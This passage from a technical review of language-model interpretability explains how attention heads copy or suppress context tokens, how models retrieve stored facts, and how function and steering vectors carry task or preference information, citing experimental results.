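
A recovery of 1 would mean that the intervention exactly cancelled the harm done by the context. Because these heads cannot carry 180% of the copying, something else must contribute to the value of 1.8.

Part of the excess comes from how recovery is measured. The context also raised the correct answer's logit, from 19.51 to 20.68, and an intervention that removes only copying should not undo that increase. If the distractor returned to 8.75 and the correct answer stayed at 20.68, the difference would be 11.93 and the recovery 1.38. The rest of the excess comes from the ablation, which pushed the distractor below its no-context logit and raised the correct answer by another 0.53. Switching off the same heads without any context lowered the distractor by 0.88, although there was nothing to copy. So the heads have other effects besides copying,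 and setting them to zero removes those too. The search also favors overshooting, because its loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even past its no-context value.

It is fairer to turn the heads off in both the run with the context and the run without it. The context raises the distractor's logit by 4.24 in the intact model, but by only 0.14 with the heads off. By this measure, the 36 heads account for about 97% of the rise.

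One example suggests that the heads do more than copy tokens literally. After "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", Llama-3.1-8B ranked "Berlin" second and "Moscow" fourth as the capital of Nigeria. Switching off the heads dropped them to ranks 53 and 68. "Berlin" was not in the prompt, so its high rank, which also depended on these heads, must have come from something like its association with Germany.

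### Are the heads specific to one relation?

The search found a different set of heads for each of 15 relations, from 30 heads for the languages of countries to 110 for products and their makers. Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to particular relations, although they noticed some overlap. If they are right, each kind of question would need its own search.

Two of their results weaken the conclusion. First, they repeated the search for capital cities five times and measured the overlap between runs as the number of heads found by both divided by the number found by either. The overlap ranged from 0.32 to 0.55, with an average of 0.43. This is far above the 0.03 to 0.05 expected by chance, but two searches on the same relation can still select quite different heads. A difference between relations is therefore evidence of separate mechanisms only if it exceeds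 the difference between reruns. Second, switching off the capital-city heads also raised the logit difference for all 14 other relations. The rise was 24% to 98% as large as the rise from switching off the relation's own heads, with an average of 53%.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested the question directly in Llama-3.1-8B with 19 types of relation in four semantic families. A typical prompt was "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They kept the 1,722 of 2,280 test prompts in which the model preferred the right answer before the fact was added and the added fact cut that answer's lead by at least 0.5. They then ran the same kind of search on single relations, on families and on a mixture of all relations, and calculated the recovery for the top 80 heads from each search.

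The 80 heads chosen from the mixture had an average recovery of 1.464, slightly more than the 1.404 for heads chosen for the exact relation. Of the 80 mixture heads, 75 also appeared in the top 80 for at least one single relation. Heads that the single-relation searches seldom selected recovered only 0.082, and 80 random heads made the result slightly worse. The general pattern held in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

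Heads still work best on the relation they were chosen for. They raised the logit difference by 4.72 on that relation, 3.16 on other relations in the same family and 2.80 on relations in other families. A mixture of 40 shared heads, 20 family heads and 20 heads for the exact relation performed best, with a recovery of 1.550. The effect on other families was 59% of the effect on the chosen relation, close to the 53% calculated from the older experiment. Both sets of data are consistent with a core mechanism shared across relations, with additions for each one, but not with fully separate mechanisms.

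The common core of shared heads is not necessary either. When Zheng and Shi excluded these heads and took the next 80 from the family rankings, recovery was still 0.959. Two sets with no heads in common can each undo most of the damage, so a list of entrainment heads describes one sufficient intervention, not the only place where copying happens.

These recoveries are also above 100%, and a gentler intervention shows that zeroing inflates them. For 100 prompts, Zheng and Shi recorded the shared heads' outputs at the answer position without the distracting fact, then inserted them into the run that included the fact. This recovered 60.4% of the lost logit difference, against 6.5% for rarely selected heads. The two methods are not strictly comparable, because the replacement acted only at the answer position while zeroing acted at every position, but 60% is a more believable estimate of these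 heads' contribution than 146%. The prompts also repeat a whole sentence frame, with "is" before both the distractor and the blank, so the shared core may include ordinary induction heads.

Liu and Chu found shared heads differently, by training a separate mask for each of 16 relations and calling a head shared if at least 8 of the masks switched it off. Their loss function avoids some of the overshooting. Its main term flattens out once the model ranks its original answer above the copied sentence, and another term penalises changes to predictions on prompts without context. Across six models, entrainment, measured as the rise in log-probability per token, averaged 2.02. It fell to 0.05 with the single-relation masks, to 1.11 with the shared heads switched off, and to 2.01 with random heads switched off.

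Liu and Chu's shared heads remove about half of the effect, whereas Zheng and Shi's outperform the specific heads. The number of heads probably explains much of this difference. Liu and Chu's shared sets contain 2% to 4% of all heads, which would be about 20 to 40 in Llama-3.1-8B. With 20 heads instead of 80, Zheng and Shi's shared set recovered only 0.207, and with 40 it recovered only 0.724.

Switching off shared heads also does less damage to other abilities than switching off heads found for a single relation. In Liu and Chu's tests, accuracy on questions without context fell by 2.3 percentage points with the shared heads off and by 6.8 with the single-relation heads off. Zheng and Shi saw the same contrast. A search on a single relation probably also selects heads that the model needs to answer questions of that type. Switching off the shared heads did hurt performance on a task that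 required learning arbitrary word pairs from the prompt, where the share of correct answers among the top ten predictions fell from 66.9% to 61.0%.

### Model size

Larger models copy random words more strongly than smaller models do, but copy false statements less strongly. Kukreja and colleagues measured the rise in logits, $E$, in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and fitted a power law $E = aN^b$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. For a single random word, $b$ was +0.22, and $E$ increased from 0.82 in the smallest model to 1.97 in the largest. For a false statement about the subject of the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about Germany's capital, $b$ was −0.33, and $E$ decreased from 9.69 to 2.30. The exponents had the same signs in Pythia models. In the first table, the rise for random words was also larger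 in the Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters than in the one with 7 billion.

Kukreja and colleagues explain the pattern by two processes that both get stronger as models get larger. A mechanical process copies words from the prompt, and a semantic process filters out words that conflict with stored knowledge. A random word doesn't conflict with that knowledge, so the semantic process doesn't filter it out. Their data fit this explanation, but they measured only outputs, so they can't show that two separate sets of components exist.

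Liu and Chu studied 26 models from seven families and used 20 of them to compare sizes. Larger models copied whole sentences less strongly, in contrast to the result for random words. For opinion statements in the Qwen3 family, the rise per token shrank from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. It also shrank with size for true statements of fact but grew slightly for false ones, the reverse of what Kukreja and colleagues found for a single word.

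The difference in measures may account for the disagreement. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so a sentence that is already probable without context has less room to rise. If larger models give true, well-formed sentences a higher probability without context, those sentences can gain less from it. False sentences could show the opposite trend, because a model with more factual knowledge gives them a lower initial probability. Scoring a whole sentence also includes the effect of induction. When the model predicts "France" in a second "Paris is part of France", the preceding words have already repeated a prefix from the prompt. Only the first token of the sentence is predicted without a repeated prefix, so sentence scores and random-word scores do not measure quite the same mechanism.

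### Copy suppression

Some heads lower the logits of words that the model is about to copy. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) described the first well-understood example, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". At the answer position, the head responds to this prediction by attending back to the earlier "love" and lowering the word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

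The difference from a copying head lies in the sign of one product. Let $e_v$ be the vector that represents token $v$ after the first feed-forward layer. When a head attends only to $v$, its contribution to that token's own logit is roughly

$$u_v^{\top} W_{OV}\, e_v$$

This number is positive for a copying head and negative for a suppressing one. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the GPT-2 head attended to a token, that token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. The head's query depends on what the model is predicting, unlike an induction head's query, which depends on the last word of the prompt. A state that predicts $v$ has a large component along $u_v$. When McDougall and colleagues used $u_v$ as the query, the best-matching key was that of the same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. They then deleted everything the head did except these two behaviours, and 76.9% of its effect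 on the model's output distribution remained.

Suppression makes ablation results harder to interpret. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to the target's logit and a later suppressor, in response, subtracts 1. Switching off the copying head also removes the suppression, so the logit falls by only 2 and the experiment underestimates the head's effect by a third. McDougall and colleagues observed such compensation on sentences that the model should complete with one of two names. After they switched off the three main heads that copy the right name, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Most of the rest came from backup heads, which start copying a name when the usual heads stop.

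It is uncertain why training creates suppressors. McDougall and colleagues suggested that they might form to correct crude copying by earlier heads, and proposed checking which appears first. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, checked this in saved checkpoints of Pythia models, using the same naming task. If a prompt begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends "John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary", but early in training it prefers "John". At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in only 31.7% of prompts, although it was getting better at predicting text overall throughout this period.

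At that point, the model already had heads that copied the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin tested this by replacing what the heads read at the first "John" with what they would have read at another name, and the heads' contribution shifted to the new name. The model still barely suppressed the repeated name. The head that later lowers it put 0.9% of its attention on the second mention at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end of training. At those three points, the head's direct effect on the name's logit was −0.03, −1.34 and −6.22.

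They also copied only this head's fully trained weights into the early model. The logit difference between the right name and the repeated one rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which closed 35% of the gap to the fully trained model. The same change closed 68% of the gap in the 410-million-parameter version and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter version. This fits the idea that suppressors correct earlier copying, although the order of events alone does not prove it. A head that responds to repetition itself, regardless of what the model was about to predict, would also attend strongly to the repeated name.

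### Repetition in base and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may also change how much a model copies. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions among 15 models. The models classified 182 nouns as living or nonliving, and each noun appeared four times, with other words in between. Each response was scored as the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. Repetition priming, the benefit of a word having appeared before, was the increase in this score from the noun's first appearance to its fourth.

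All seven base models gained between 5.04 and 6.89, and the number of intervening words made no difference. Most instruction-tuned models gained less, their gains generally shrank as the gap between appearances grew, and two of the eight ended up worse than at the first appearance. Base and instruction-tuned models differed in a similar way on a sentence-completion task.

Ren and Wang then ranked the attention heads by how well their attention to earlier occurrences predicted priming, and switched off the top ten.

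| Model | Priming, intact | Top ten heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 6.89 | 2.62 | 6.12 |
| Qwen2.5 base | 5.52 | 1.84 | 5.21 |
| Llama 3 instruct | 2.05 | 1.97 | not given |
| Qwen2.5 instruct | 2.31 | 2.14 | not given |

Priming fell by 62% and 67% in the base models and by 4% and 7% in the instruction-tuned ones. Ren and Wang conclude that both types of model retrieve earlier occurrences, but that later processing in instruction-tuned models filters the result.

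The evidence for the base models is good, but the result for the instruction-tuned models is hard to interpret. Attention barely predicted priming in these models (absolute correlations were below 0.12), so a ranking based on that relationship may have picked the wrong heads. Other experiments suggest that instruction-tuned models have heads that control copying. The random word rose slightly more in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than in the base model, and Liu and Chu's masks for single relations reduced the Instruct model's entrainment from 2.14 to −0.02.

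The task also measures more than entrainment. The prompt keeps earlier answers, such as "Word: tiger Answer: living", so when "tiger" returns, the model can copy the label that followed it, much as an induction head would. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier labels with dots, average priming in base models dropped to 0.70, about 15% of the original effect. A word's later appearances also follow more worked examples than its first, and the extra examples could help even with a new word. The experiment therefore shows that instruction tuning changes how a model uses repeated material, but it is weaker evidence on whether a word without its label still raises its own logit. Whether it does matters when a prompt forbids a word, because the instruction has to mention that word.

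### What copying predicts for readouts and patches

If copying explains a rise, changing the cue should change which word becomes more probable. For example, replacing "Asia" with "Africa" before the question about Greece should raise the probability of "Africa" instead of "Asia". Related words that are absent from the prompt should gain much less probability than the cue. If they gain as much, as "Berlin" did after the false statement about Germany, copying cannot be the whole explanation.

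Copying should also show up in readouts of the model's internal states. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output vectors to a state from an earlier layer. At the answer position, it should show no advantage for the cue word until the layers that contain the copying heads, then a rise, and possibly a fall where suppressors act. Direct logit attribution splits the final logit into the amounts each component added. It should give large positive shares to heads that attend from the answer position to the cue. Suppressors would attend to the same place but have negative shares, so the total can be small even when copying is strong.

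Activation patching gives a more direct test. The run with "Africa" is the donor and the run with "Asia" is the recipient. Inserting the donor's state at the cue position, in a layer before the copying heads, should raise the probability of "Africa" and lower that of "Asia". The same patch after the last copying layer should have no effect, because the heads have already read the information from that position. At the answer position, patching should have no effect in early layers and a full effect in late ones. Patching only the values that the copying heads read from the cue, as Dahiya and Blondin did with names, should be enough to change which word becomes more likely.

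Changing the prefix separates induction from entrainment. In a prompt of the form [A][B] … [A], replacing the first [A] with an unrelated token removes the match an induction head depends on. Any remaining rise in the probability of [B] must come from another mechanism.

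## Association and task state: a token raises a different word

"France" in a prompt can make "Paris" more likely even when the prompt contains no "Paris" to copy. The link must then come from the model's weights, either as a stored association or through a change in the task the model carries out. Adding "capital" to a prompt changes the task, so it would raise the probability of "Paris" in a prompt about France and of "Rome" in a prompt about Italy.

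Associations affect models' answers even where they make no sense. A model told that a man likes yellow may say he drives a school bus. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) named this semantic leakage and found it in 13 models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites a correlation of −0.48 between a word's surprisal in GPT-2 (its negative log-probability) and its similarity to the words before it. In GPT-3 the correlation was −0.46 or −0.61, depending on the word vectors. But related words occur together in ordinary text, so any good predictor would produce such correlations whatever its mechanism, and finding the mechanism requires interventions inside the model.

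### How a fact reaches the answer position

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts in each of two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, and found three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the subject to the state at its last token, here "Music".
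2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is owned by", to the answer position.
3. Attention heads at the answer position read the subject's state and write the requested attribute.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tests the first step by using the model's output vectors to rank tokens from the subject's state, then counting how many of the top 50 appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share approached 50% in the later layers. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Setting the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers to zero at the subject's position cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

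To test the other steps, they stopped the answer position from attending to chosen words in a few neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the answer position first, and the attention heads then use it to select from the subject's attributes.

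Attention and feed-forward layers can both raise the target's logit at the answer position. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer's output ranked the final answer first for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. Just before a head extracted the answer from the subject's state, the answer's average rank there was about 1,000, so the heads do more than copy an answer that already ranks first. In 30.2% of these extractions, a head's own weights linked the subject's tokens to the answer, so attention heads store some associations too.

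A cue can also raise a different word without being the subject of the prompt. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) changed only the year in prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The right answer is "Real Madrid" for 2010 and "Juventus" for 2020. In all four models tested, the year affected the answer by two routes. In early and middle layers, the player's name attended to the year, which changed the state at the name. From the middle layers onward, the answer position also attended to the year directly, and upper feed-forward layers turned this signal into a preference for the right club. An experiment that patched only the state at the player's name would miss the direct route.

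### Feed-forward layers as stored key-value pairs

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat each neuron in a feed-forward layer as a memory, with its input vector $k_m$ as the key and its output vector $v_m$ as the value. For a state $x$ at the answer position, the direct contribution of one memory to the logit of target $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\; g(k_m^{\top} x)\;\, \tilde u_t^{\top} v_m$$

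A cue can raise the target by changing $x$ so that memories with favourable values become more active.

A memory can also respond to a combination of words. The formula in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a bias to each key's dot product. Suppose "France" and "capital" each add 1 to that product, the bias is −1.5, and $g$ turns negative numbers into zero. Either word alone then gives zero, but both together give 0.5. If the value's dot product with the output vector for "Paris" is 4 and the scale $\rho$ is 1, the logit of "Paris" rises by 2.

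Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied what keys respond to in a trained 16-layer model with 4,096 memories per layer. They sampled 160 keys and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In lower layers, the passages often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. An association with a word several positions back would more plausibly depend on keys that respond to a topic.

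The values are harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the next word in the example that most strongly activated its key in up to 3.5% of memories, compared with 0.0004% by chance, so some memories store a direct link from a pattern to the next word. But a typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's memories, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from every individual memory's top token. The link from "France" to "Paris" may therefore be a sum of many small contributions.

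### How training creates associations

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived which associations a model learns first. Their theory covers a transformer with attention but no feed-forward layers, and it represents each token by its own coordinate. Every weight matrix then has one row and one column per token, so its entries are scores for pairs of tokens. The theory uses three statistics of the training text:

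- The bigram matrix $\bar B$ has entries $\bar B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - P(i)/|V|$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. An entry is high if token $j$ often comes directly after token $i$.
- The interchangeability matrix $\Sigma = \bar B^{\top}\bar B$ gives two tokens a high score if the same words tend to come before them.
- The context matrix $\bar\Phi$ has a high entry $\bar\Phi_{ij}$ if $j$ often appears anywhere earlier in a text that continues with $i$.

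After $s$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, starting from very small weights, the leading terms are

$$W_O \approx s\eta\,\bar B, \qquad V \approx \binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^{\top}\bar B^{\top}, \qquad W \approx \left(3\binom{s}{4}+2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\,\bar Q$$

Here the output matrix $W_O$ turns states into logits, the value matrix $V$ sets what attention outputs, and the attention matrix $W$ sets which tokens it attends to. The matrix $\bar Q$ combines the other statistics to score how well one token predicts what follows another. The binomial terms give the order of learning, with a leading term for $W_O$ from the first step, for $V$ from the second, and for $W$ from the third.

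Multiplying the value and output matrices gives the effect of attending to token $a$ on the logit of token $t$, up to a constant:

$$\big[\bar\Phi^{\top}\bar B^{\top}\bar B\big]_{at} = \sum_k \bar\Phi_{ka}\,\Sigma_{kt}$$

Attention to "pond" raises the probability of "fish" because "pond" often appears before "fish". It also raises the probability of words that could replace "fish", even if they mean something different. For example, in the children's stories that Im and colleagues used, "sad" was one of the words most interchangeable with "happy".

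The theory matched a three-layer model trained on these stories. With a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights stayed above 0.998. With a rate of 0.05, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes through the data, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. The theorem itself guarantees much less. It requires

$$s \le \frac{1}{\eta}\min\!\left(\frac{5}{8\sqrt{T}},\; \frac{1}{12L}\right)$$

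where $T$ is the text length and $L$ the number of layers. With $T = 200$ and $L = 3$, this allows five steps at the lower learning rate and none at the higher one, so the later agreement is an experimental result. In Pythia-1.4B, which also has feed-forward layers, the match was strong early in training and then weakened, starting in the earlier layers. The theory is therefore a better guide to how associations begin than to how a fully trained model gets from "France" to "Paris".

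### Several routes to one fact

If early layers load a fact into the subject's state, the next question is which layers are needed. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for the smallest set of layers sufficient to retrieve a fact in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

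The first step was to find the layer at which the fact that Angela Merkel is German becomes available. Copying the state at "Angela Merkel" after one layer into all later layers at the same position stopped any further processing there. The earliest layer at which the model still answered "German" was taken as the point where the fact becomes available.

Next they looked for layers the model did not need. They kept a path of a few layers at the name's position and fed each one the output of the previous kept layer. The layers in between received states from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. To find alternative paths, a second search removed the limit on where a path could end.

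| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer at which the fact is available | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different path that also works | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer at which the alternative ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

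The term "non-contiguous" fits Qwen better than Llama, where two-thirds of the main paths skip no layers. The evidence that retrieval takes several layers is strong in both models. When Hochman and colleagues supplied only the last state on the path to the later layers, Llama failed on 44.5% of its prompts and Qwen on 56.1%, so that state was often not enough by itself. Later words in the prompt must also have used the name's state from earlier layers.

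The alternative paths show what a model can do under intervention, but Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses them in an ordinary run. The depth of the paths also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received the latest state from the path instead of the Bill Gates states, Llama's alternatives ended at layer 17.73 on average. The search probably missed many working paths, though, because it always took the largest possible jump.

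Redundancy can mislead a search for a single location. Suppose either of two routes can deliver "German" on its own. Removing one leaves the answer unchanged, so each route looks unimportant. Inserting the right state into one route restores the answer, so whichever route the experimenter tries first looks like the place where the model stores the fact. If the model instead needs both routes, removing either one destroys the answer, and restoring only one does not bring it back. Distinguishing these cases requires removals and insertions at both single locations and pairs of locations.

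A component's measured importance also depends on the method. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared four rankings of 24 attention and feed-forward layers for factual recall. A method based on swapping content between prompts ranked the first feed-forward layer first. Setting outputs to zero ranked it ninth, direct logit attribution eleventh, and another attribution method thirteenth. The low rank from direct logit attribution is unsurprising for an early layer, because that method omits effects that pass through later layers.

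### A task as a vector

The prompt "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:" leads a model to answer "bad". The first two pairs establish the task of giving a word's opposite, and "good" is the query. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a representation of the task, called a function vector, to the end of the prompt.

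*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) sets out the calculation and extends it to written instructions. It first averages each head's output over many prompts for a task. Next it inserts each average into shuffled prompts, where the model has trouble finding the answer, and measures how much the right answer gains. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the best heads:

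$$v_{\text{task}} = \sum_{(l,h)\,\in\,\text{best heads}} \bar a_{l,h}$$

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes how adding the antonym vector to the prompt "good:", with no examples, makes the model answer "bad".

A good task vector produces different answers to different queries. If it acted only through the output vectors, it would favour the same tokens every time, so later layers must combine it with the query. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often contain information about the set of possible outputs, but this information alone could not reproduce the vectors' effect.

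*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found effective vectors mainly at the colon before an answer, and the method failed to produce the task at all in Gemma 3 models. A negative result at one position is therefore weak evidence against a task state.

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for the equivalent in instructions, using OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They paired instructions that apply to the same words, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym" and a request for its comparative form. They then copied the state at the instruction's last token into a run that contained only the query and a filler token. Doing this at certain layers moved the right answer up the ranking. The model had therefore formed a usable representation of the instruction before reading the query.

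A linear classifier could tell the tasks apart from these states with over 98% accuracy, across 200 rewordings of each instruction. Inserting the states from two layers together improved the result by more than the sum of the gains from inserting each alone. However, the main measure, reciprocal rank, exaggerates such differences. Suppose each of two changes alone moves the answer from rank 100 to rank 10, a gain of 0.09. If both together move it to rank 1, the gain is 0.99, even if their effects on the logit only add. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found the same pattern in the logits of the 7-billion-parameter models, which is better evidence of a real interaction.

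They also propose that instruction vectors select circuits. In the 1-billion-parameter models, different instructions used nearly the same heads in the earliest layers and different heads later on. This fits the idea of a task state that directs later processing, but the evidence comes from tracing the strongest attention links without intervening on them, so it doesn't establish that the instruction vector caused the later heads to differ.

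### A preference as a steering vector

An instruction can also express a preference. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, compared a model with "You love cats." in its system prompt to the same model with a neutral one. For a state $h$, system prompts $s_{\text{trait}}$ and $s_{\text{neutral}}$, and user prompts $x$, the average difference is

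$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

They measured it at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A steering vector is a vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to its states.

The experiments were designed to explain how a second model can pick up the preference by training on number sequences that the first one wrote. Removing $v$ while the prompted model wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the later effect on the second model. Adding $v$ to a model without the preference prompt made it write numbers that passed the preference on. These results make $v$ a good summary of what the prompt contributes to the number sequences, but they are less direct evidence of how the prompt affects the prompted model's own next answer.

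Blank and colleagues tested this more directly with 16 animals. They added each animal's vector to a model with no preference prompt, then asked about its preferences. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never produced the named animal. A prompt that mentions frogs could still raise the probability of "frogs" through heads that attend back to the word. Without the prompt, those heads have no such word to attend to, so one average vector can miss part of the prompt's effect.

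*Beyond Owls* (2026) found another limit by training a steering vector directly on a numerical task. On whole numbers, the vector performed about as well as a model that had learned the task from another model's outputs, but it did clearly worse on values between them. This is evidence against reducing a learned skill to one vector, but weaker evidence against reducing a preference for cats to one.

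### Telling association from task state

The two explanations predict different results when the experimenter measures more words, changes the cue's role, or moves its effect to another prompt.

| Test | Association | Task state |
|---|---|---|
| Measure other possible answers | Mainly the target and close relatives rise | Many valid answers rise, including some unrelated to the cue |
| Mention the cue without giving it a role | Much of the rise remains | The rise mostly disappears |
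| Add one vector to unrelated prompts | Little effect, or the same word each time | The answer changes to suit each query |

An experimenter can test other answers by comparing the target's change in logit with the average change for the rest of its class and for similar words outside it. If "France" adds 3 to the logit of "Paris", an average of 0.5 to those of other capitals and nothing to those of other nouns, most of the effect is specific to "Paris". Niwa and colleagues found such a specific effect when they replaced the state at the player's name in the 2020 run with the one from the 2010 run. This raised the answer for 2010, lowered the one for 2020, and barely changed answers for other years.

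A rise in probability across a whole class of words is harder to interpret. Im and colleagues' theory predicts that associations spread to interchangeable words, but similar output vectors could also cause such a rise. A general effect can also depend on particular words. Pucci and colleagues found that a sentence raised the use of its grammatical construction in the next sentence more when the two shared a noun.

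A prompt that mentions the cue without asking for the task can test whether the cue alone raises the answer's probability. An example is "The word antonym has seven letters. good:". If the probability of "bad" rises as much as it does after an instruction to give the antonym, the word "antonym" is probably enough to cause the increase.

Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, ran this kind of test on semantic leakage. In "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", the cue, koalas, has nothing to do with Michael. All nine models gave answers closer to the cue more often than chance, and four did so more often than when both sentences were about the same person. The measure counts how often an answer moves towards the cue, not how far it moves.

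Their test of gender stereotypes measured the size of the shift in four base models. The log-odds of female over male pronouns moved towards the stereotype both after "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" and after "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". Averaged over 124 stereotyped cues, the shift was 0.81 when the person engaged with the cue and 0.66 when it was only nearby, so 81% of the effect remained. These shifts multiply the odds by about 2.2 and 1.9. Copying probably doesn't explain them, because the prompts contain no female or male pronouns. The controls were imperfect because even neutral cues moved the odds slightly towards female pronouns, but that error cancels in an average over female and male stereotypes.

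A vector moved to unrelated prompts can raise a word's probability without changing the task. For example, adding a large enough multiple of the output vector for "cat" just before the final scores will raise "cat" after any prompt. The new prompts should therefore call for different answers, as "good:" and "hot:" do for antonyms. A test of a preference can reverse the question. Blank and colleagues note that a model that has picked up a preference for cats never names "cat" as its least favourite animal, whereas a mechanism that simply raised "cat" would raise it there too. A random vector of the same length provides a negative control.

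Niwa and colleagues also tested whether a single vector could transfer a year's effect from one prompt to another. They averaged the change the year made to the states of other subjects and added the average to the state of the subject being tested. In each of the four models, this recovered at most about a quarter of the effect of the subject's own state. Most of the year's effect through the subject was therefore specific to that subject.

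## Similar output vectors: a shift that spills over to other tokens

A token's logit can also rise because the model has raised the logit of another token with a similar output vector. The cue affects the logits at the answer position through a single change, $\Delta s$, to the final normalised state there. That change moves the logit of every token in the vocabulary, including some that may be unrelated to the cue.

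### How one change moves many logits

In terms of lengths and the angle $\theta_v$ between $\Delta s$ and the output vector of token $v$, that token's logit changes by

$$\Delta z_v = u_v^{\top}\Delta s = \lVert u_v\rVert\,\lVert \Delta s\rVert \cos\theta_v$$

Suppose the state has two dimensions and the output vectors are (1, 0) for "owl", (0.6, 0.8) for "087" and (0, −1) for "cat". A change of length 2 along the vector for "087" is $\Delta s = (1.2,\ 1.6)$. It adds $0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2$ to the logit of "087". It also adds 1.2 to the logit of "owl" and subtracts 1.6 from the logit of "cat". The table shows how the probabilities change when "cat" starts as the most likely answer.

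| Token | Output vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 087 | (0.6, 0.8) | +2 | 0.001 | 0.031 |
| owl | (1, 0) | +1.2 | 0.010 | 0.138 |
| cat | (0, −1) | −1.6 | 0.989 | 0.831 |

"Owl" becomes about 14 times as likely, even though the change was exactly in the direction of the output vector for "087". The rise in its own logit multiplies its probability by 3.3, and the fall of "cat" multiplies it by another 4.2. A logit increase that spills over from another token doesn't always raise the probability, however. If all three tokens started out equally likely, "owl" would drop from 0.333 to 0.304, because the logit of "087" rises more.

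The length of the output vector matters as well as its direction. If the vector for "owl" were (2, 0), the same change would add 2.4 to "owl", more than it adds to "087". The cosine similarity between the two tokens' vectors would still be 0.6, because it ignores length.

A change can raise one token's logit without raising another's, even when their output vectors are similar. For example, a change of (0, 2.5) adds 2 to the logit of "087" and nothing to the logit of "owl". Their similarity predicts a spillover only for changes along the part the two vectors share.

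### More tokens than dimensions

Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions, so most of its output vectors must overlap with some others.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, worked out what this shortage prevents a model from expressing. Imagine a table of logits with one row per prompt and one column per token. It is the product of a matrix of final states and a matrix of output vectors, so its rank is at most $d$, the number of dimensions. In other words, the logits of $d$ suitably chosen tokens fix all the others. In the example above, every possible state gives

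$$z_{087} = 0.6\,z_{\text{owl}} - 0.8\,z_{\text{cat}}$$

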